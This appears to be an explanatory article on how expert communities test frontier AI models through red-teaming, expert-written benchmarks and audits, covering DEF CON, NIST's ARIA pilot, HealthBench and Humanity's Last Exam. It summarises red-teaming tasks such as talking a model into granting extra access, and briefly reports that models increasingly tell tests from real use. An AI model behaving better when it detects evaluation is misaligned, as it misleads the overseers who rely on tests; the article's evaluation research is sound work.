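# Expert communities as independent evaluators of frontier AI models

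## What it means for a community of experts to test an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It answers questions on subjects as different as virology, tax law and yesterday's news. The company that builds it (the developer) usually tests it before release and publishes some of the results. Since about 2023, people outside those companies have tested the models too, many of them from fields that have little to do with computing. Mathematicians have set problems, physicians have graded medical advice, and journalists have checked answers about current events.

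Experts form a community if they share a field's training and standards, whether or not they belong to a common society or association. Somebody still has to design the evaluation, recruit the experts and publish the result. This organiser may be a scientific academy, a charity, a government agency or the developer itself, and much depends on which it is.

### Why outsiders with field knowledge

Developers decide what to test and what to publish, and they leave a lot out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most by third parties, on how much detail they gave about matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context), developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.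 The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers searched for third-party studies topic by topic. A study that didn't test for bias would rarely have been counted under bias, while a developer's report that didn't test for it scored zero.

Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta documented tests for bias and harm with its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely with the latest release in the study. One interviewee at a developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

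Outsiders cannfind out everything about a model. For example, only the developer knows what it paid its data workers or how much computing a training run took. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also points out that a developer that gives outsiders access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their assessment.

Experts can notice errors that ordinary users would probably miss, as a small exercise in London in October 2023 suggests. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked 40 postgraduates in health and climate science to draw scientific falsehoods out of Llama 2, a Meta model. According to the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, the model's answers cast doubt on settled matters, such as the human part in rising carbon dioxide, and were flatly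 certain on unsettled ones (for example, "there is no such thing as 'long Covid'"). The organisers concluded that the scholarly tone of both kinds of answer could create an illusion of trustworthiness, particularly for non-experts. Lay graders would probably have rated that tone highly. Llama 2 is long obsolete and newer models make such mistakes less often, but if anything this makes grading harder, since the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that only a specialist would notice.

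A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A program can mark thousands of answers quickly if it has an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, but someone has to write that key. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to have language models draft it. RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America. One model pulled the abnormal findings out of existing written reports on chest X-rays, and another sorted them under 12 headings. Seventeen chest radiologists then looked at the images themselves, three to an image. In 619 of 1,000 cases, the majority did not fully accept the suggested labels. That figure overstates the models' failure a little, because it counts "agree mostly" as disagreement (the radiologists had not used the two options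 consistently). Even so, the key would have been poor if nobody had checked it.

For open-ended answers, evaluators increasingly use a second language model as the grader. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine governments and the European Union), tells evaluators to validate such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score and away from what they set out to measure. In medicine, researchers have mostly continued to use human graders. Of 142 studies covered by a 2024 review, *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, 80 had medical professionals judge the answers, 53 relied on examination questions, and the rest mixed the methods.

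### Red-teaming, expert annotation and audit

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly, and it produces examples of failure. In the London exercise, each participant played assigned roles, including a profiteer selling an untested product. One participant got the model to write an advertisement for an imaginary clean-burning oil derivative, with invented statistics. In two hours the group submitted more than 260 responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. The model's safeguards generally held on familiar topics such as COVID-19 and climate denial, but were easier to get past on specific scientific topics. Advisers from the two fields had helped choose what to test, suggesting topics such as the disputed evidence on the weedkiller glyphosate.

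The organisers thought the specialists' knowledge had helped to expose particular weaknesses. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much it helped, because no group of non-specialists tried the same tasks. The 260 submissions also do not give a failure rate, because participants sent in conversations once they had got what they wanted. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations on its advisory panel, warns that when a red team finds no risks, this does not show that the risks are low. It adds that the team's make-up and instructions can change the outcome considerably.

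In expert annotation, experts write the test questions, write the marking criteria or grade the answers, and the result is a score. This can take a lot of work. For NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical advice, 29 physicians produced 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible courses of action, an average of three each, according to AMBOSS, a medical software company. Organisers can often reuse the material to test the next model and compare the two, but any mistake in the answer key affects every score. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer be used to tell them apart, which Bengio and colleagues call saturation.

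An audit is an independent check of a model, a benchmark or a developer's claim against a stated standard, ending in a verdict on whether it meets that standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a much stricter definition. It separates verification (checking whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power was used in training) from evaluation (measuring the properties of a system or the company behind it). It uses the term "frontier AI audit" only for third-party work that does both with deep access to non-public information. It also proposes four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors should be able to rule out both honest error and deception by the company.

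Expert communities rarely get that kind of access. They can instead test the public version of a product against the standards of their own profession, as a newsroom might with its rules on accuracy and sourcing. This is an audit only in the looser sense. It can show that an assistant misquotes its sources, but not why it does so.

In practice, these forms of testing overlap. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, came from physicians who were trying to find weaknesses in the models. This red-teaming produced examples that annotation then turned into a score.

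### Who organises the tests

A learned society advances a field of knowledge, as the Royal Society has done since 1660. A professional association, such as the American College of Radiology, represents people who practise an occupation, so it has to consider their livelihoods as well as the truth about a model. Some bodies do both. Scholars can also organise themselves for a particular project without a standing body, as mathematicians did for First Proof. ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard network that ran NOHARM, is a more permanent group of this kind.

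Non-profits often represent a cause or a constituency. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, announced a project with academic psychiatrists to develop benchmarks for how AI tools respond to people seeking mental health support (NAMI, 2025). Public agencies have more staff and closer relations with developers, but they have not settled on a method either. The members of the government network agree that an evaluation needs a clear objective and should be repeatable in principle. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), reports that they had not agreed on what to prioritise when money and staff are short, or on how much to publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

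Developers also recruit their own expert panels. The expertise can be as good as anyone's, and the developer can pay for a lot of it. But OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tested its own models on it, so the results aren't independent, though they may well be right. OpenAI's product for clinicians came first with a score of 59.0, ahead of the physicians' own written answers at 43.7.

Formal societies have rarely evaluated frontier models themselves and have mostly issued guidance. The evidence is best for American medicine, where societies are numerous and well funded. The American Medical Association's *AI Specialty Collaborative* brings together 21 specialty societies to work on policy, education and resources for physicians. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS) task force described in *Artificial Intelligence and Specialty Societies* has inventoried its members' AI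 activities and developed safeguards. Neither group lists testing models among its main activities. This may be partly because societies are publishers with copyrights to protect. A CMSS (2025) risk chart discusses warning potential infringers that societies intend to prosecute copyright violations aggressively.

The exceptions are few, and radiologists account for most of them. RSNA built the chest X-ray benchmark already mentioned. Its benchmarks site also includes a test on abdominal CT scans, and others are planned. An earlier RSNA contest was far larger, with 1,537 working algorithms, but these were narrow programs for finding cancer in mammograms, not general-purpose models.

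The American College of Radiology joined the hospital group Mass General Brigham in a challenge at its 2025 annual meeting, where members judged radiology reports drafted by generative AI. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* lists 113 radiologists, 117 reports and 2,840 evaluations. The college announced that Pennsylvania won the trophy for participation among state chapters, with 790 cases. If a case counts as one evaluation, Pennsylvania supplied more than a quarter of the total. The preliminary results reached the trade press through Harrison.ai, which had a model in the challenge, and this is a poor way to publish an independent test.

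### How experts mark answers

A rubric is a written list of criteria that experts or a program use to grade an answer. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct three for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants domain experts to help write rubrics, with explicit criteria for every score level. A good rubric makes graders more consistent, but it doesn't account for merits or dangers that its writers did not foresee.

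In blind grading, the grader does not know which system produced an answer. The radiologists at the annual meeting graded this way. Blinding guards against brand loyalty and, when human answers are included, against prejudice for or against machines, although a model's habitual style can sometimes reveal which answers it wrote.

A held-out set consists of test items that the organiser keeps from developers so that they cannot train a model on them. Wei and colleagues started with 1,000 X-rays and kept 381 on which at least two of the three radiologists accepted all the labels. They chose 200 of these, favouring rare and multiple findings, then released 100 and reserved the other 100 for RSNA's exclusive use. Because the reserved items are secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. The filtering also excludes cases on which the radiologists could not agree, however common such cases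 are in hospitals.

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same answer. The raw percentage can mislead, because two graders who approve of most things will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two graders agree on 80% of answers and that each approves 70%. If their verdicts were independent, both would approve 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of the answers and both would reject 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader instead approves 90% and raw agreement stays at 80%, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls slightly below zero.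 The low score is reasonable because these two graders never reject the same answer.

In measuring agreement, the choice of comparison matters as much as the formula. Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 for their radiologists, which counts as substantial by a common rule of thumb. But they compared each radiologist with the majority of the three who had read the image, including that radiologist's own vote. Three people tossing fair coins would each match the majority three times out of four, for a kappa of 0.5. So 0.622 is much less impressive than it sounds, and agreement between any two of the radiologists must have been lower. The figure for airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, was only 0.484 by the same method. When experts disagree this much, a model's "wrong" answer may be the minority opinion.

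Most of the evidence on frontier models comes from six cases. Members of the public and invited specialists attacked chatbots in the United States and Singapore. Academics wrote very hard questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the First Proof group set problems from its own unpublished research. Physicians wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench. Public broadcasters checked AI assistants' answers about the news, and virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

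| Case | Form | Organiser | Experts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exercises, United States and Singapore | Red-teaming | Non-profits in the United States; a public agency with a non-profit in Singapore | About 2,200 participants in the United States, mostly not specialists; about 50 specialists in person in Singapore | August 2023; late 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert annotation | Center for AI Safety (non-profit) and Scale AI (company) | Nearly 1,000 | January 2025 |
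| First Proof | Expert annotation | Ad hoc group of mathematicians | 11 in the first round | From February 2026 |
| HealthBench | Expert annotation, with some material from red-teaming | OpenAI (developer) | 262 physicians for the original version | From May 2025 |
| AI assistants and the news | Audit, by means of expert annotation | European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | October 2025 |
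| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert annotation | SecureBio (non-profit) and partners | Dozens of virologists | April 2025 |

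## Public red-teaming exercises in the United States and Singapore

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House statement, called it the first public assessment of this kind. The organisers were AI Village, a group that meets at the convention, and two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Humane Intelligence ran the London exercise with the Royal Society two months later and then helped organise three larger exercises in 2024.

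The White House and several technology companies sponsored the contest. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the companies whose models were tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Most of the testers were convention-goers who lined up for a seat. About 2,500 people were in line before the doors opened on the first day, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. The organisers also brought in 220 students and others from 18 states.

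*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks, set out on a board like a television quiz. In one task, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the contestant had to talk it into granting extra access. In another, the contestant had to make the model claim a qualification, such as a therapist's licence. Harder tasks earned more points. Seven judges assessed the results, and the winners received a graphics card from NVIDIA.

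OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organisers' 2024 report, which covers more than 17,000 conversations. The most successful attempts were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A user who sounded sure of a false claim could often get the model to agree, so people with no bad intentions could mislead themselves in the same way. This is probably the event's most useful finding, and a team looking only for clever technical exploits might have missed it.

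The models also did not push users towards more extreme views. When a user was aggressive, the models mostly matched the user's tone and in a few cases calmed things down. But the contestants were playing a timed game, so these results show what the models wrote and are only weak evidence of how it would affect someone who held extreme views.

The report could not rank the companies because the conversations carried no vendor labels and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra safety layers. The report's authors included staff of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, but they described their analysis as independent. They also called the report a "preliminary exploration". ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* noted that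 the report did not claim to settle how common the problems were.

### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a more structured design in September and October 2024. The pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme included an online red-teaming contest open to any adult resident of the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account of the 2024 exercises, puts enrolment at 457. The organisers had invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security specialists.

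By their account, the contestants attacked three language models in three scenarios. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST's report on the whole pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), counts seven applications from five organisations. Both figures could be right if several applications shared a model or the contestants saw only some of the applications.

The tasks were deliberately harmless, which let members of the public take part without handling anything dangerous. Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel planner state false information. According to the instructions printed by NIST (2025), the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, the recipes for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and the travel plans for confident falsehoods in general. However, developers train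 their models to withhold dangerous information and have little reason to train them to withhold the ending of a sitcom, so how well a model withholds spoilers is weak evidence of how well it withholds dangerous information.

NIST counted an application as failing if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. Without the second condition, an application that refused every request would have had a perfect record.

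After each scenario, the testers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. Seven annotators separately labelled 508 dialogues, which came from red-teaming, ordinary use by "field testers" and scripted prompts. The annotators judged that the application had broken its rules in 185 cases and had not in 445. They could not tell in 111 cases and did not reach the question in another 223. A separate tally, which NIST labels "calibrated", has 49 yeses and 218 noes. The share of yeses among the clear verdicts is 29% in the first tally and 18% in the second. The two may cover different dialogues, but it would be risky to quote either figure as the violation rate.

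NIST combined annotations and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10 and published examples for three applications. The travel planner scored 2.88, the television guide 4.29 and the meal planner 6.30. NIST warns that comparisons between these scores are not meaningful, since each application does a different task. The scores also call for caution because each is the highest of the scores from three kinds of testing. The meal planner's 6.30 came entirely from a small number of scripted prompts. Its score from red-teaming was 3.39, slightly lower than the television guide's 3.55.

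*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which presents the same three examples, draws on the perceptions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers and on annotations of 196 sessions. These are far fewer people than the 457 who enrolled. Some presumably never finished, and others may have tested applications outside the examples. The paper does not rank the models, because its method does not yet account for measurement uncertainty. It reports that judgements were more favourable than unfavourable overall, and that unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules recurred. These findings are modest for a national exercise, although the main purpose of a pilot is to try out the method.

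### The CAMLIS event and its missing report

The 30 highest scorers in the pilot were invited to a second, in-person round at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues do not say how the pilot's scores were calculated. One of the 30, who has a doctorate in the humanities, described the event in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, as collaborative work on systems ranging from basic chat to video avatars. Choosing the top scorers was sensible for finding weaknesses, but it made the results even less informative about what ordinary users encounter.

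Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, names the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Working in two teams, the testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's own list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for this work.

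According to The Decoder, the red-teamers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. One model's protections failed in several languages other than English, and other systems could be made to disclose personal data. Some of NIST's risk categories were reportedly too vague to use in practice.

The report on the event was never published. A participant confirmed this in a later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and Kennedy and colleagues, writing a year after the event, still refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder describes the event as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

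The reason the report went unpublished is less certain. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The participant hints at the same explanation by noting that the date was January 2025. However, a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. NIST did publish its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, so the new administration had not stopped the agency from publishing all red-teaming results. But that pilot dealt with recipes and television spoilers, which were unlikely to be politically sensitive. Political caution seems the most likely explanation, though the direct evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

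Company representatives attended the event, so the owners of the four systems probably learned about the flaws. Other developers, and anyone who wanted to check the figure of 139, did not get the details.

### Singapore's test of bias in nine languages

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran its challenge with Humane Intelligence in the last months of 2024. Some testers took part online, and about 50 specialists attended an in-person event in Singapore from 3 to 5 November. The testers looked for bias in models' answers across nine countries and languages. According to the University of Tokyo's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), the challenge was held because most red-teaming had concentrated on Western concerns, while harmful content differs between cultures.

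Local expertise was hardest to replace in this exercise. A grader who has never heard a particular slur or stereotype about people from a province will not recognize it, and translation may remove it altogether. Scoring is also difficult because people within one country disagree about what counts as a stereotype. If the graders for one language are stricter than those for another, the model will appear more biased in the first language even if it behaves identically in both.

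Kennedy and colleagues, who include a member of the Singapore agency, report no failure counts by country or model. They say that the exercise produced data for building benchmarks and a method other countries could reuse, and that Singapore's government was pursuing further work on both.

### Why a count of successful attacks is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of inputs a system answers badly divided by the total number in a defined set, such as all the questions about medicines that users send to a chatbot in a week. Red-teamers instead choose inputs they expect to cause trouble and abandon approaches that aren't working, so the 139 findings from CAMLIS have no denominator. Twice as many testers, or another two days, would almost certainly have produced more findings, though the systems would have been just as safe.

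ARIA's questionnaire included a question about how many attacks each tester had tried, which is the denominator of a success rate, but testers had to decide for themselves where one attack ended and the next began. A tester who argued patiently over 20 messages in a single attempt and one who made 20 separate attempts could report very different success rates from similar work.

Persistence changes the result even when everyone counts in the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this for the "attack success rate", the usual score in research on red-teaming. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

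1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose an attack works once in a hundred attempts. A tester who makes 5 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing it work, one who makes 100 has about a 63% chance, and one who makes 392 has about a 98% chance. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one method received credit if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the other had to succeed with a single response. In its *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, NIST encouraged testers to go through the scenarios several times. Repetition helps testers find failures, but it makes any percentage reported later harder to interpret.

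Then there is the grader. Let the true failure rate be the share of answers that really break the rules. The rate that a grader reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the grader judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The grader catches 90% of the first system's failures but wrongly flags 30% of its good answers. For the second system, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good answers. The reported failure rates are therefore 60% and 46%, and a buyer who saw only those rates would pick the second system even though both fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each system. Readers of the DEF CON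 results could not have done this because the vendors were unlabelled.

A points system also distorts what contestants look for. DEF CON contestants had an average of less than two and a half minutes for each of the 21 tasks. Extra points for harder tasks partly offset this, but anyone who wanted to win the graphics card still had reason to pursue easy points and give up on systems that were hard to break. The exercise would probably have missed a serious failure that took an hour to find, however many people took part.

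These biases mostly make the numbers higher than what ordinary users would experience, but they can also hide dangers. A criminal may have weeks to spend on one target. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A newer model might therefore behave better during a red-teaming exercise than elsewhere.

The exercises are still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which one genuine example shows that a failure is possible, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how common it is. To estimate how common it is, organisers need a sample of normal use. ARIA's field testing was a step towards that because people planned meals and trips much as they might at home, but 19 testers are too few to reveal much about rare failures.

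### How instructions change the result

Red-teamers' findings also depend on what the organiser tells them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some did not define harm, while others defined every category of it. Two exercises that appear to test the same model for the same danger may therefore differ substantially in what they tested.

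The researchers then tested five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. They adapted each set to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI agent used each version to prepare 100 attacks, and the researchers ran these against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The attacking model, its method and the grading stayed the same throughout, so differences in results between versions came from the wording.

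Broad instructions and very specific ones led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Short and long texts also did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. The patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a frontier model as both attacker and target.

Organisers still have reason to keep their definitions. An instruction can raise the success rate by steering attackers towards easy or trivial failures, and without a definition it is hard to say what counts as a success. The bigger limitation is that the red-teamers were AI agents. Language models are notoriously sensitive to wording, whereas a person who finds an instruction unclear can ask a question or ignore it. Psychologists have shown that people respond to framing too, so human red-teamers are very likely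 to be affected, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit which harms a red-teaming exercise can find, and that organisers should publish those instructions along with the results. NIST did this for ARIA. Its instructions included examples of the failures it wanted, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu, which may well have encouraged testers to look for similar failures. NIST also asked testers whether they had come across harmful results outside the scenario, so they could report problems that the instructions had left out.

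### The charge that such events are for show

Feffer and other colleagues had already criticized red-teaming more broadly in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They argued that policymakers and companies were offering it as an answer to almost every worry about AI, although its methods lacked structure and nobody had agreed on what it should achieve. Used this way, it risked becoming "security theater" that reassures regulators without making AI much safer.

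Several facts about the exercises support this objection. Companies chose whether to take part. At DEF CON, they lent their models to an event backed by the White House, and readers of the report could not tell which companies had done badly. The public got no report after CAMLIS. After either event, a company could truthfully say that independent testers had examined its system, and a listener might take this to mean that the system had passed.

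Kennedy and colleagues defend public exercises mainly for their coverage of possible harms. They argue that a company's own team often lacks diversity and tends to look for harms the company has already listed. General lists of harms also miss the norms of the places where people will use a system. A public exercise can recruit from a whole country or region, and it gives small firms that build on other companies' models testing they could not afford alone.

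Other supporters care as much about the participants as about the findings. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. It describes public participation as a way to teach people how these systems fail and to put communities' own concerns on the agenda. After DEF CON, Sven Cattell of AI Village similarly argued that many more people need to learn how to assess models (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*). An event can teach these skills even if its data are poor.

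The coverage argument is plausible, and the language failures at CAMLIS are the sort we would expect if it is right. But Kennedy and colleagues were largely judging their own events, and they report no comparison of a public team and a company's team testing the same system under the same rules. Without one, it is hard to say how many of the public's findings were new to the developers.

The objection about rigour has had some effect. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes DEF CON's 2024 contest as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. The 2024 contest moved away from hunting for one-off prompts and tried to simulate a realistic evaluation of a language model. The objection about publicity is harder to meet through better design, because somebody has to agree in writing beforehand that the results will be published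 whatever they are.

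## Humanity's Last Exam: a thousand contributors and a disputed answer key

Unlike a red-teaming exercise, an exam puts the same questions to every model, so the scores are comparable as long as the answer key is right. Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best-known exam academics have written for frontier models, and critics have attacked its answer key more than any other part.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, organised and funded the exam, which they released in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which they published in *Nature* with their contributors, reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

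Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be harder than older exams, on which the best models were already scoring near the maximum. They were getting more than 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. The new exam has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone.

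About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer, so a program can do the marking. The organisers had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compare each answer with the key and told it not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. This keeps the marking consistent, but a tested model that answers correctly loses the point if the key is wrong.

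### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, equal to $200 for each public question. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors had to supply a question, an answer, a detailed explanation, and their name and institution. The question had to be original or a non-trivial synthesis of published information, and a quick web search should not turn up the answer. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research. The organisers did not accept open-ended questions, matters of opinion or anything about weapons of mass destruction.

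Each question first went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also to two o1 variants if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed the remaining questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mostly to help its author make it clearer and easier to mark. This left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private to check whether models did suspiciously better on the public ones.

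None of these reviewers had to establish that the answer was right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' original paper, reproduces the instructions, under which reviewers did not need to verify the full accuracy of a question writer's explanation if this would take more than five minutes. That is very little time for a question that only a specialist could write. But if a proper check took two hours, checking all 13,000 questions would have taken 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person.

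After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty in which members of the public reported errors. The organisers verified each report, asking the question's author where appropriate. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but not without one, and removed those with easily found answers. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking site, some of the removed questions were replaced from a backup pool. The leading models scored about the same afterwards.

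### Why the filter concentrates wrong keys

A model can be marked wrong on a question because its answer is wrong or because the answer key is. The filter keeps the question in either case, so it keeps nearly all the questions with wrong keys while removing most of the sound ones.

As a made-up example, suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The models then solve 760 of the 950 sound questions, so 190 survive. All 50 questions with wrong keys survive too, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. (This ignores the occasional case where a model makes the same mistake as the question's author.) So 50 of the 240 surviving questions, or about 21%, have wrong keys.

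More generally, if e is the share of submissions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve:

share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

With e = 0.05 and s = 0.80, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), the same 21%. Nobody knows the true values of e and s for Humanity's Last Exam, so this is not an estimate of its error rate. But the share of wrong keys rises for any plausible values, and rises faster as models improve. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, slightly more than half of the surviving questions have wrong keys, even though the contributors are just as careful. Anyone who repeated the exercise with the models of late 2026 would need much better checking than the organisers had in 2024.

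Fewer than a fifth of the 70,000 attempts produced a question that passed the filter. If every attempt had been a separate question, the filter could have multiplied the share of wrong answers in the key by more than five. The true effect was probably smaller, because contributors could revise a question and try again, so many attempts were presumably versions of the same question.

The organisers encouraged authors to change details, such as the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. But an author who keeps changing a question until every model fails may have made it harder or just ambiguous, and the models' failure doesn't show which.

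Human review can undo this only if reviewers reject questions with wrong keys more often than sound ones. In the example, if questions with wrong keys were half as likely to pass review as sound ones, the share of wrong keys would fall from 21% to about 12%. A five-minute check will catch some errors, but it will catch the fewest in the most specialised questions, which are the ones the exam was meant to collect.

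The filter also affects what the exam shows about overconfidence. The organisers asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%, and computed a calibration error, which measures how far the stated confidence is from the actual share of correct answers. The error was 89% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1, and the organisers concluded that the models failed to recognise when a question was beyond their ability.

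The exam's questions were chosen partly because GPT-4o and o1 had failed them, which made both models look more overconfident than they were. Even a perfectly calibrated model, one that is right on 80% of the answers it is 80% sure of, would look overconfident if it were tested only on questions it had got wrong. GPT-5 came out after the questions were chosen, so its calibration error of 50% is better evidence of real overconfidence. That figure is probably still too high, because a model that is confident and right counts as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

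### What the audits found

The organisers audited the exam before releasing it. They recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions. When a student objected to an answer, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The first audit showed which kinds of question tended to be faulty, such as those that relied on rounded numbers or came from authors whose questions reviewers had often rejected. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and audited another 200. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. If that figure is based on 200 questions, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

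In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its software on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Its staff found many of the questions puzzling and reviewed them with experts in both fields. They reported that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

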